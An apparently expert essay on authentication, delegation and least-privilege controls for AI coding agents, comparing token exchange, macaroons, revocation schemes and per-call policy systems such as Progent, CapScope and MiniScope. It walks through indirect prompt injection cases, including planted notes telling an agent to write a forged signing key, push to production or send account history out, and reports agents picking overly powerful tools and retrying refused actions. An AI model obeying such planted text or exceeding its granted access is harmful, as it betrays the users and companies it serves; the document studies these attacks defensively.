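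The counts of stolen secrets vary even more. Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0’s impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope* reports Wiz's figure of roughly 400,000, about twelve times the number of different secrets that GitGuardian counted. Duplicates probably explain much of the gap, since GitGuardian's total was 294,842 before it merged them. Neither figure can be converted into access-days, because nobody has published what each key could reach or when its owner withdrew it. But the attacks suggest that 30 days is a reasonable guess for at least some owners.

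One-hour tokens would have helped a good deal here, because a token published on GitHub at noon would be useless to anyone who found it the next day. Malware that remained on a laptop could still request new tokens, so the company would also have to find and clean the infected laptops.

### The choice for 200 laptops

The combined design has two signing keys, one at the identity provider and one at the server that signs the workload certificates. If a service requires credentials from both and checks that they name the same agent, a thief needs both keys. If each key has a 0.5% chance of being stolen and the thefts are independent, the expected exposure is 0.005 × 0.005 × 1,000 × 2 = 0.05 access-days a year. In practice the same few administrators probably look after both keys, so the real figure is higher. If services accept either credential alone so that they keep working during an outage,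 the theft of either key can expose everything, and the expected exposure doubles from 10 to about 20. Stolen laptops add about as much as they do under the directory, provided the thief doesn't maintain access.

For Dana's company, a directory with short-lived tokens looks better than separate local keys, mainly because an administrator can stop a known thief with one change. The company should add workload certificates if it has the resources to run them, and it should avoid shared keys in any design. At the same rate of theft per laptop, a two-person company with separate keys on its two laptops would lose only about 6 access-days a year, so the effort of running a directory could easily outweigh the benefit.

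| | Local: separate keys on each laptop | Central: directory and identity provider | Combined: central issue, local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one theft | 5 access rights per laptop; all 1,000 if laptops share keys or malware reaches every machine | 5 per laptop; all 1,000 and every other principal with the signing key | 5 per laptop; all 1,000 with one signing key, unless services require credentials from both issuers |
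| Speed of withdrawal | Slow: someone must cancel five keys at five services for each laptop | Fast once someone notices: one change stops new tokens, and old ones soon expire | Fast once someone notices, but a certificate may work for up to an hour |
| Quality of logs | Scattered across services; useful only if someone records which laptop has which key | The same agent name in every service's log, if the company can get the logs | As in the central design, with evidence of the machine and process as well |
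| Behaviour in an outage | Agents keep working unless the service itself fails | Agents lose access as their tokens expire | Certificates last 30 to 60 minutes; access that also needs a token ends when the token expires |
| Administrative cost | Low for a few laptops; high for 1,000 keys | Moderate: registration, roles and a central service to protect | Highest: all the central work, plus a certificate server and a helper on every laptop |

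## Whose authority does an agent use, and can it pass it on?

Dana's coding agent can open the pull request for the rounding fix in three ways. It can impersonate her by presenting her credential as if it were Dana. It can act for itself, with rights that the company gave to the agent alone. Or it can act for Dana under its own name, which is delegation. The code host's log differs each time:

| How the agent acts | Author in the log | Acting program in the log | Rights it can use |
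|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana | None | Everything Dana may do |
| For itself | Coding agent on Dana's laptop | None | Everything the agent may do |
| For Dana, under its own name | Dana | Coding agent on Dana's laptop | What Dana delegated |

Impersonation hides the agent, but if the agent acts under its own identity, the log omits Dana. Code hosts commonly stop people from approving their own pull requests. If the log lists only the agent, Dana can approve a change she asked for without any colleague reviewing it. A code host that has both names can refuse her approval.

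An agent with no user, such as one that checks every night for outdated libraries, can still reasonably act for itself. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper from Huawei's research centre in Germany, proposes a stricter rule that agents work only under a user's delegation. Somebody on the platform team would then have to delegate to the nightly agent, and it would stop when that person left. For a job like this, a recorded owner seems sufficient.

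### Token exchange

The usual way to get both names into the log is token exchange, an extension of OAuth from 2020 in which a program trades tokens it already has for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, cover both impersonation and delegation. If the code host accepts tokens from the company's identity provider, delegation works like this:

1. Dana signs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies her.
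2. The harness authenticates with the agent's own credential and receives a token that identifies the agent.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the provider's authorization server and asks for access to the code host.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can contain a "may_act" field that lists who may do so. Otherwise the server relies on company policy.
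5. The server signs a new token and returns it.

The new token might contain this (a real one gives the time as a count of seconds):

```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-dana-laptop" },
  "aud": "code-host",
  "scope": "open-pull-request",
  "exp": "10:40"
}
```

As in the earlier token for the test database, the subject ("sub") is Dana and the actor ("act") is her agent. If the harness sends only Dana's token in step 3, the server can return a token with no "act" field, and the code host will treat the agent as Dana. A company can therefore use token exchange everywhere and still end up with impersonation. (An outside code host with its own authorization server would need the Identity Assertion grant, which begins with the same exchange.)

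Naming both Dana and the agent in a token also doesn't determine whose rights the code host should apply. If the scope is as broad as "all repositories" and the code host checks only Dana's rights, the log will be correct but the agent will have her full access to those repositories.

### The confused deputy

Checking only the agent's permissions is no better. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of the billing file in that folder. The compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to change. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It has wide access, and someone who lacks that access gets the program to use it for them.

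Suppose Dana's company also runs a code-search agent on a server. The agent can read every repository and answers questions from all 200 developers. Omar, a contractor, isn't allowed to read the payroll repository, but he asks the agent how payroll calculates bonuses. The repository checks the agent's permissions and lets it read the code. The agent then gives Omar the answer, though nobody has stolen or forged a credential. An outsider could do something similar by hiding an instruction in an issue report.

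Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth doesn't prevent this, because a service checks only that the token is valid and has the right scope. They consider tools behind one MCP server especially exposed. The tools share the server's privileges, so someone can steer a tool that normally handles harmless input into taking a sensitive action.

The remedy is to allow only what three separate sets of rights have in common:

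effective access = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's grant

Leaving out any one of them causes a different failure:

- Without the user's rights, Omar can read the payroll code through the code-search agent.
- Without the agent's rights, Dana's coding agent can read the production database and approve pull requests, because Dana can.
- Without the task's grant, her agent can change rows in the test database, because she and the agent both may, although fixing the rounding error only requires reading them.

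An agent that serves several users has to work out this overlap for each request, so every request must identify the person who made it. A single token that covers everything any of its users may read would recreate the problem.

The agent's memory is harder to control. If Dana asks about payroll on Monday and the harness saves the answer, the agent can repeat it to Omar on Tuesday without an access check, because it never reads the repository. Zhou and Zhang raise a related problem, in which the agent still has a saved result after losing access to its source. The company should keep a separate memory for each user or record who may see each saved item. In a group chat, where everyone reads the answer, the agent should use only the rights that all members share.

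### A delegation the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose putting the user's own signature on the delegation. Dana would sign in to the identity provider and register her agent there. A service would then receive three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the ordinary signed statement from the provider about who logged in.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can also describe its capabilities and known limits.
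- The delegation token states what the agent may do for Dana and until when. It contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash, and Dana signs it.

In token exchange, the authorization server signs the result, and the evidence that Dana agreed is the server's record. In this proposal, a thief with the provider's signing key would also need Dana's key, or would have to pass off another key as hers. But every user needs a signing key and has to look after it.

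Access rights don't show whether an agent can process the data it receives. The agent-ID token addresses this problem. In an example from South and colleagues, an agent that can process only text logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent produces a diagnosis without using the video. The physician overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With a token describing the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

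They also see a legal benefit in delegation that outsiders can check. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by a representative's actions if an outsider could reasonably believe the person had authorized them. Checkable delegation leaves less room for argument about what the outsider could reasonably believe. It wouldn't let a company avoid responsibility for its agent's actions, though. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, even though the airline argued that it wasn't liable.

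South and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to sign in separately for each service, much as they do when setting up a new email program, and that the provider can follow an agent's activity from service to service. An agent could skip the sign-ins by presenting the delegation token directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token is still current.

When one agent hands work to another, South and colleagues want the receiving agent to turn its instructions into a precise list. If a project-management agent asked an accounting agent for financial data, the accounting agent would reply that it takes this to mean read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent would then approve and log that interpretation. This creates a good record, but somebody still has to enforce the limits. If the accounting agent belongs to another company,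 Dana's company has to trust the other company to enforce them.

### Delegation as a live record

Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while an agent's circumstances keep changing. They would store delegations as links in a graph, together with the organisation's existing permissions, and check the graph at each request. A link can set conditions, such as an expiry time or a place of work, and limit how far along a chain the authority can be passed. A limit of zero means that the agent can't pass it on.

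An agent may open a file only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to and a chain of delegations connects the agent to a human who may open the file. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a planning agent that delegates document reading to one helper and code changes to another. The first helper reads a design document that contains a malicious instruction to push code to production. The helper may well try to do so, but the check fails because its delegation covers only reading.

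They prove that whenever the system grants an agent access, there is a human with that permission, a valid chain from that human to the agent, and an active session. But the proof doesn't require that human to be the user who made the request. The check they describe takes only an agent and a resource. If Dana and Omar both delegate to the code-search agent, it can use Dana's permission to read the payroll code even while answering Omar. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a confused deputy when users share an agent. A company could fix this by giving the agent a separate entry for each user, or by adding the user to every check.

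Speed doesn't look like an obstacle. In tests on a laptop with up to about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, at most 32% longer than with the human permissions alone. The mean rose more, to as much as 2.2 times the baseline, because some checks in the larger graphs were slow. These ratios are approximate, since the data was synthetic and the runs with agents included writes that the baseline runs didn't. A bigger drawback is that every request depends on a central authorization service, which could have an outage.

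### Three agents in a row

Suppose Dana's coding agent asks a test agent to reproduce the rounding error, and the test agent asks a data agent to fetch some sample invoices. Each handover should narrow the authority. The coding agent may read the whole test database until 10:40. The test agent needs only the invoices table, and the data agent needs that table only until 10:30.

A macaroon can enforce this narrowing without a trip to the identity provider at each handover. Birgisson and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a token to which any holder can add a restriction, but from which no later holder can remove one. It uses HMAC, a standard keyed hash, which turns a key and a text into a fingerprint. Nobody can compute the fingerprint without the key or work backwards from it to find the key. If *k* is a secret that only the database knows, *id* identifies the original grant and *cᵢ* is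 the *i*th restriction, the seals are:

s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

So each seal serves as the key for the next one. In the example:

1. The database creates the grant *id*, "read the test database until 10:40", computes s₀ and gives both to the coding agent.
2. The coding agent adds c₁, "invoices table only", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It sends *id*, c₁ and s₁ to the test agent but keeps s₀ to itself.
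3. The test agent adds c₂, "before 10:30", and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It sends *id*, c₁, c₂ and s₂ to the data agent.
4. The data agent presents all four to the database. Starting from *k*, the database recomputes the three seals in order. If the last one matches s₂ and both restrictions hold, it answers the query.

To remove the 10:30 limit, the data agent would need s₁, which it never received and can't calculate from s₂. It could add a new line that reads "before 12:00", but the 10:30 limit would still apply, because the database requires every restriction to hold.

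In its basic form, a macaroon is a bearer token, and its seals don't establish who added each restriction. Only a service that knows *k* can check the seals, so the coding agent needs a separate macaroon for the code host. The seals also don't ensure that the original grant was sensible. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that chooses an agent's permissions by matching their meaning to the task and then issues them as macaroons. The macaroons stop those permissions from growing but can't correct a bad match.

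Attenuation also fails to protect a shared total. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system needs a common record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. The system must check what is left and reserve it in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the same purchase.

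### What tokens record about a chain

The company could also route each handover through its identity provider, with a new token exchange every time. The data agent's token would then contain one "act" field inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "data-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "test-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-dana-laptop" }
    }
  },
  "aud": "test-database",
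  "scope": "read-invoices",
  "exp": "10:30"
}
```

The outermost "act" field identifies the agent now using the token, and the earlier agents are nested inside it. This gives a much better record than a macaroon does, because an investigator can trace the request back to Dana. But Jones and colleagues tell services to ignore the inner names when deciding on access. The token also doesn't record what each earlier agent was allowed to do, so the database can't check whether the authority narrowed along the way. It has to rely on the authorization server to have refused any request for broader authority.

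*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an IETF draft that reached version 11 in July, describes a short-lived signed token for requests that pass through several services inside a company. The token carries the identities of the user and the calling program, along with the context of the request, through the whole chain of calls. If Dana's agent queries a billing service about invoice 8841, and the billing service queries the database, the billing service and the database can both receive a token with Dana's name and that invoice number. If an attacker controls the billing service and changes the invoice number in the token, the signature no longer matches.

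The database still has to compare the query with the token. If it checks only the signature, the attacker can leave the token unchanged and request a different invoice. A Transaction Token is designed to keep the same context from call to call, so unlike a macaroon, it doesn't let each agent add a restriction that later agents can't remove. It also works only within one trust domain.

McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft from April, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated agent across access tokens, Transaction Tokens and the signed statements that programs exchange for tokens. The specifications also lack a common way to state whether the actor is an AI agent or another kind of program.

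### When a grant in the middle ends

Suppose Dana cancels the task at 10:25, while the data agent is still fetching invoices. If the database checks tokens on its own, the data agent can continue until its token expires at 10:30. With macaroons, the database can refuse the original *id*, which stops all three agents at once. In Ibrahim and Li's graph, an administrator deletes the link from Dana to the coding agent, and the helpers fail their next check unless another chain supports them.

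That exception matters because agents often share helpers. Suppose Omar's release agent also delegates to the test agent. If Dana's coding agent withdraws its delegation, a system that stops everything further down the chain will stop the test agent and the data agent, which also stops Omar's work.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define more precisely who should lose access. They treat the delegations as a graph *G* and withdraw a single link *e* instead of a whole agent. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, such as Dana or Omar, by an unbroken chain of valid delegations, the agents that should lose authority are:

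T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

An agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn link. Before the withdrawal, reach(*G*) contains the coding, release, test and data agents. Without the link from the coding agent to the test agent, it still contains all four, because the test agent remains connected through Omar. T(*e*) is therefore empty, and no agent loses its authority.

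If the release agent withdraws its delegation at the same moment, the test agent and the data agent should both stop. But a system that works out each withdrawal separately against the original graph finds no agents to stop either time, so both keep running. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 such combinations on randomly generated graphs, and adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. Software that accepts withdrawals therefore has to calculate the combined effect of simultaneous ones.

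Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for agents. Stopping everything below the withdrawn link gave the right answer in only 35.7% of cases. It wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent had another valid grant. VERA scored 100%, but this means little because its own definition supplied the right answers. The researchers also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often companies would face the problem. Their search of 28 outside applications is slightly better evidence that sharing is common. Of the 47 graphs it yielded, 31 had at least one component with more than one parent. But many of those graphs contained loops, and the links came from the structure of the code, not from actual grants of permission.

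VERA's rule could also create a confused deputy. After Dana's grant ends, the test agent still has Omar's authority and may still have Dana's unfinished job in its queue. If its requests don't identify the grant they rely on, it can finish her job with his authority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular chain needs a different rule, as does access that several people must approve. For a coding agent's helpers, I would want each request tied to its chain, even though this stops some work that could have continued.

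Withdrawing permission doesn't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang note that it blocks future reads but doesn't recall data an agent has already sent or cancel a request a service has already accepted. If the coding agent's request to open a pull request timed out just before Dana cancelled, the pull request may or may not exist. Ending the grant prevents a second attempt, but someone still has to check the code host to see whether the first one succeeded.

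### Chains across companies

If the test agent asks the supplier's agent for help, a withdrawal also has to reach the supplier. Dana's company can search its own records for everything that depended on the withdrawn link, but those records don't include the supplier's agent. In the LangGraph replays, a search limited to one company's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company.

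The supplier has to decide which issuers to trust, and according to Otsuka and colleagues, a service that receives an agent from another company also typically has no way to confirm that the chain in the agent's token is genuine. The two companies also have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one uses "billing-read" and the other "finance-viewer", neither system can automatically determine whether the second is narrower than the first, so neither can enforce attenuation.

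VERA addresses part of this with signatures. The company that delegates signs each link, and the company that receives it signs a list of all the links its agent has accepted. A recipient can then check who should lose authority without calling a central service. The signed list stops a dishonest sender from leaving out a surviving link to make an active agent look cut off. In the LangGraph replays, the checking software rejected all 260 attempts to do this. A check took just under half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, and a company would need to run it only when a withdrawal arrived.

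Both companies still have to exchange keys beforehand, and VERA doesn't handle a company that signs contradictory statements. Privacy could be a bigger obstacle in practice. The proof for a withdrawal is about two-thirds the size of the full signed graph, so Dana's company would have to show the supplier much of how its agents work together.

VERA also doesn't deliver the withdrawal notice. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many requests an agent can make before the notice takes effect as *v* × (TTL + δ). Here *v* is the agent's request rate, TTL is how long a credential or saved permission stays valid, and δ is the delay before the notice arrives. If an agent sends one query a second, its token lasts another 20 minutes and the notice takes one minute to arrive, it could make 1 × (1,200 + 60) = 1,260 queries after Dana cancelled. Cutting the token's remaining life to one minute would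 reduce this to 120.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, goes further for payments. It describes an agent as "a subject of authority, not a source of it", and proposes checking whether a person's grant is still current each time an agent tries to pay. If it is, the agent gets a credential that works once, for that exact payment. This would close most of the gap, but every payment would need a status check and a new credential. That seems reasonable for a bank transfer but excessive for each of a thousand database queries.

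For now, Dana's company would do better not to pass authority to the supplier's agent. Her coding agent can instead send it a question with a few made-up invoices that reproduce the error. The supplier's agent can then look for the bug without access to the test database, and Dana's company has no permission to withdraw afterwards.

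## How are permissions limited to what a task needs?

Dana's coding agent can pass every identity check and still do something nobody wanted. Suppose it runs the billing tests and the output includes an official-looking note saying that the signing key has changed and that pasting a new one into `src/auth/keys.py` will fix the build. The agent is allowed to write to its own branch, so it makes the change. If the reviewer misses it, whoever planted the note can forge logins to the company's product. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads while working as an instruction. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) starts from a very similar attack. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, for example by misreading "clean up the test data" and deleting a table.

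Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) argue in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that authentication and delegation may both be necessary, but neither implies that a particular request is authorized. In their model, a request includes the agent, tool, operation, arguments, resource and circumstances. The same agent with the same token can send a request that fits its task and then one that doesn't.

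### Why roles and prompts fall short

All 200 coding agents share one role, so the role has to cover everything any of them might need. Organisations were granting too much access long before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. In *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, Cao, Meng and colleagues partly blame OAuth for this, because it doesn't give developers the tools to request and enforce minimal access.

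Agents do use their excess permissions, most of which would do no harm if left unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, where 6 of them chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Dana could tell her agent to use the weakest tool that works, which would probably help, but the planted note could still override that instruction, as it could any other in a prompt. Developers can train models to ignore such notes or add a classifier to detect them, but both methods sometimes fail. Bouras and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on coding editors succeeded up to 84% of the time. To enforce a rule, the company needs a check outside the model that runs after the model proposes an action and before the action is carried out.

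### A check on every call

For the rounding fix, the policy might contain these rules, and the harness would refuse everything else:

| Tool | Calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Read file | Any file in the billing repository |
| Write file | Files under `src/rounding/` |
| Run command | `pytest`, which runs the tests |
| Query database | Reads of the invoices table in the test database |
| Open pull request | From the agent's own branch of the billing repository |

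The agent first proposes to write to `src/rounding/invoice.py`. The harness pauses the write, finds a rule that covers both the tool and the path, and lets the call run.

After reading the planted note, the agent proposes to write to `src/rounding/../auth/keys.py`. This path begins with the permitted folder, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the real target is `src/auth/keys.py`. The harness has to resolve the path before comparing it with the rule. It then refuses the call and tells the model why, and the agent can carry on with the rounding fix. Commands need the same care, because `pytest; curl` also begins with a permitted word. CapScope, the system Bouras and colleagues built, splits a compound command and checks each part.

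The policy allows bad edits to the rounding code as well as good ones. It also can't control what `pytest` does once it starts. Because `pytest` runs code from the repository, the agent still needs a sandbox.

Two standards fit into this process at different points. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, applies when the harness asks for a token. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "open-pull-request", which doesn't name a repository or branch. NIST says that concern about such coarse labels led to the extension, which lets the harness describe the access in detail:

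```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "pull-request",
  "actions": ["open"],
  "repository": "billing",
  "branch": "agent/rounding-fix"
}]
```

The authorization server can approve this description and attach it to the token, but the code host still has to understand and enforce it.

AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, applies at each call. The part of a system that stops a call is its policy enforcement point, and the part that compares the call with the rules is its policy decision point. AuthZEN gives them a common format for the question and the answer:

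```
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "coding-agent-dana-laptop" },
  "action": { "name": "write" },
  "resource": { "type": "file", "id": "src/auth/keys.py" },
  "context": { "user": "dana", "task": "rounding-fix" }
}
```

The decision point returns `"decision": false`. With a common format, the company can use one policy service for its harness, database gateway and code host, and replace that service later without rewriting all three. Neither standard gives guidance on what the rules should be.

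The harness must also run exactly the call that it checked. Silverlock notes that a DPoP proof covers a web request's method and address but not its body, so a valid proof does not verify the tool's arguments. An approval can also become outdated before the call runs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue while the system lowers the agent's trading limit. If the worker that empties the queue treats the order as already approved, it carries out a trade that the current limit forbids. Shajari proposes attaching a version number to each approval and refusing it if the agent's authority has since changed. He has tested this only with a simulated broker.

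Dana's company would probably have to add these checks itself. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common toolkits for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but, by default, don't check whether each call is authorized.

### Progent: rules that change during the task

Zhou and Zhang sort recent research on agents' access into work on writing policies, handling identity and delegation, enforcing rules at each action, and controlling where data goes. They recommend measuring both what agents did in tests and what unauthorized effects their permissions still allowed. The experiments on Progent and CapScope measure the agents' behaviour, while those on MiniScope measure the permissions.

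*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules on tool names and arguments. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether each change would allow any call that the old rules refused. If so, Progent asks for approval; otherwise it applies the change automatically.

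The main tests used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, that plant instructions in what the agent's tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. With gpt-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. A simpler defence, which removes unneeded tools before the task starts, stopped fewer attacks and let the agent complete fewer tasks, because it can only keep or remove a whole tool. Three injection detectors also did badly.

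However, these runs approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval therefore gave no protection, and the low attack rate depended on the rule-writing model resisting the planted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver would detect this, so the objection matters mainly when the approver accepts everything. Three attacks that Shi and colleagues aimed at the updates raised the success rate only slightly. Fewer attacks succeeded when they refused all expansions than when they approved them automatically.

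Progent also helped agents that were already more resistant to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, it cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. It doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent writes back to the user, because those need no tool call.

### CapScope: different rules for each sub-agent

CapScope is closer to Dana's situation because Bouras and colleagues tested it on coding. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task will need. The harness checks this prediction and fixes it as the upper limit. Each sub-agent then gets only the permissions within that limit that its job requires.

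In the tests, an orchestrator gave work to a runner, which ran the failing tests, a patcher, which edited the code, and a verifier, which ran the tests again. The planted text asked for ordinary actions such as running a script in the project or writing to one of its files. The researchers compared four arrangements on five small Python bugs, with the text in five different places and three attempts at each combination:

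| Rules | Planted action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of dangerous files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all four agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list achieved almost nothing, because the planted actions didn't look dangerous. The shared policy did better, but it had to permit source edits for the patcher, which let the runner make them too. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 runs, and the harness stopped it in all but three, where the planted text was in AGENTS.md, an instruction file the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks succeed when a grant is wider than the job needs, or when planted text influences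 which permissions the orchestrator passes on.

Runs with rules took about twice as long as runs without them, partly because the model often tried again after a refusal. It did so in 27 of the 34 runs where it proposed the planted action. A person watching could have stopped these attempts, but the tests had no human approver.

The shared policy resembles Progent with its updates turned off, yet it let 44% of attacks through. Differences in the attacks probably explain much of the gap. An attack that tells an agent to email a stranger usually needs a recipient that the task doesn't, while many of CapScope's attacks used permissions that the repair required. Dana's company therefore shouldn't expect Progent's 1% on its own code. CapScope's 4% is also uncertain, because it comes from small repairs and a single model, qwen3.5-flash.

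### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the calls in an agent's plan and finds the least access that covers them, using the OAuth scopes that services already publish. This is difficult because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available methods can be authorized through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. The paper doesn't test attacks.

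MiniScope gives each scope *s* a cost, normally the number of methods it allows, and solves:

minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), so that at least one chosen scope covers every planned call

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a plan has two calls. A scope with five methods covers the first, a separate scope with six covers the second, and a scope with eight covers both. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would allow 11 methods, but MiniScope would choose the single scope with eight.

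If that single scope also had 11 methods, the two choices would tie, and neither would include all of the other's methods. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Counting methods also gives deleting a calendar the same weight as listing its events, though a company could set different weights.

MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the running time in tests that used invented requests to ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Asking GPT-5 to choose the permission scopes instead added about $0.063 to the cost of each request when a task involved several applications.

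Zhu and colleagues also applied their solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only features for reading email, but it requested permissions covering 50 methods, including some that change or delete email, when access to 32 methods would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector included an optional permission to modify and delete files. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

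There are no published results for any of the three systems with the strongest models of late 2026. Such models may follow fewer planted instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with gpt-4o, so outside checks could help less than they did in the main tests. Later papers mostly identify questions that the experiments left out. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from removing authority once the agent no longer needs it. MiniScope's "Always allow" button shows the difference, because it authorizes every later call even if the user has forgotten why they chose it.

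### Access that only narrows

In August 2026 Cloudflare published the Agent Access Model, Silverlock's design for handling that problem within a task. Each kind of task has a template defined in advance. When a task starts, the system combines the template with the user's and the agent's rights and any limits set by the resource owner to set a ceiling on access for the duration of the task. Nobody can raise the ceiling, and work that needs more access has to start as a new task.

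Access can also shrink as the agent works, through what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. In his example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to a messaging channel. Its template also lets it contact the processor's support desk. The ratchet works like this:

1. The agent requests the report, and the harness holds the response back from the model because company policy marks it as protected.
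2. The system removes access to the processor and its support desk. Only the two ledgers and the summary remain.
3. The harness and the network controls each confirm that they have applied the new limits. If one doesn't answer, the model never gets the report.
4. The harness releases the report, and the agent goes on to read the ledgers.
5. A planted note in one ledger tells the agent to send the full account history to the support desk. The harness refuses the call, and the network blocks any direct connection.

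This deals with a weakness in ordinary per-call rules, which might permit both reading the report and contacting support, even though a read followed by a write can move data somewhere it shouldn't go. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope has the same weakness.

The finance agent can still post its summary because the format allows only a status and some totals, with no free text. A coding agent can't work within such a format. If Dana's agent reads real customer invoices and then opens a pull request, it could copy a customer's details into a test or a comment. The company would have to either block pull requests after any such read, which would stop the agent from finishing its task, or accept some risk of a leak. For coding, keeping protected data out of the test database looks more useful than the ratchet.

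Silverlock calls the model a reference architecture and reports no test results. The design includes tested parts, such as token exchange and DPoP, but existing standards don't cover the ratchet or the way the harness and network share its state. CapScope's results give some indirect support for fixing a ceiling before the agent reads anything. No comparable evidence shows how many attacks the ratchet would stop, how much legitimate work it would block or how long confirmations would take. Silverlock expects a broad ratchet policy to refuse harmless actions as well as harmful ones. The shared state is another central dependency, and an outage there would stop any task waiting for protected data.

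### When a person has to approve

A person can recognise a bad request that the rules allow or that a model has misjudged. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, human review of the first policy and every expansion of it reduced attack success to 0%. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow payments to an arbitrary recipient.

People who are asked to approve many requests may stop reading them. NIST compares frequent requests from agents to attacks that send login prompts to someone's phone until they tap "approve". Silverlock compares them to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people clicked through it. Both comparisons are plausible, but neither source measures how people respond to agents. Zhu and colleagues simulated about three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation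 on 18 to 60% of them, depending on the type of user. Because simulated users don't get tired, this result shows how many prompts people would get but not how carefully they would read them. None of these works provides the important figure, which is how often a person approves a harmful request after fifty harmless ones.

A company can reduce the number of prompts without that figure. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. If Dana's agent made 50 calls in a task, and each result led to one update, she would see about three prompts instead of 50. Longer coding tasks might produce more.

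Dana could also approve the whole plan. The agent would tell her it intends to read the billing code, query the invoices table, edit the rounding function, run the tests and open a pull request. She would approve this once, and the harness would refuse any call outside it. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" of this kind as a way to reduce fatigue. MiniScope already works from a plan, but shows the user the permissions the plan requires. In one of its examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks for a broader permission, and the user can see that something has changed.

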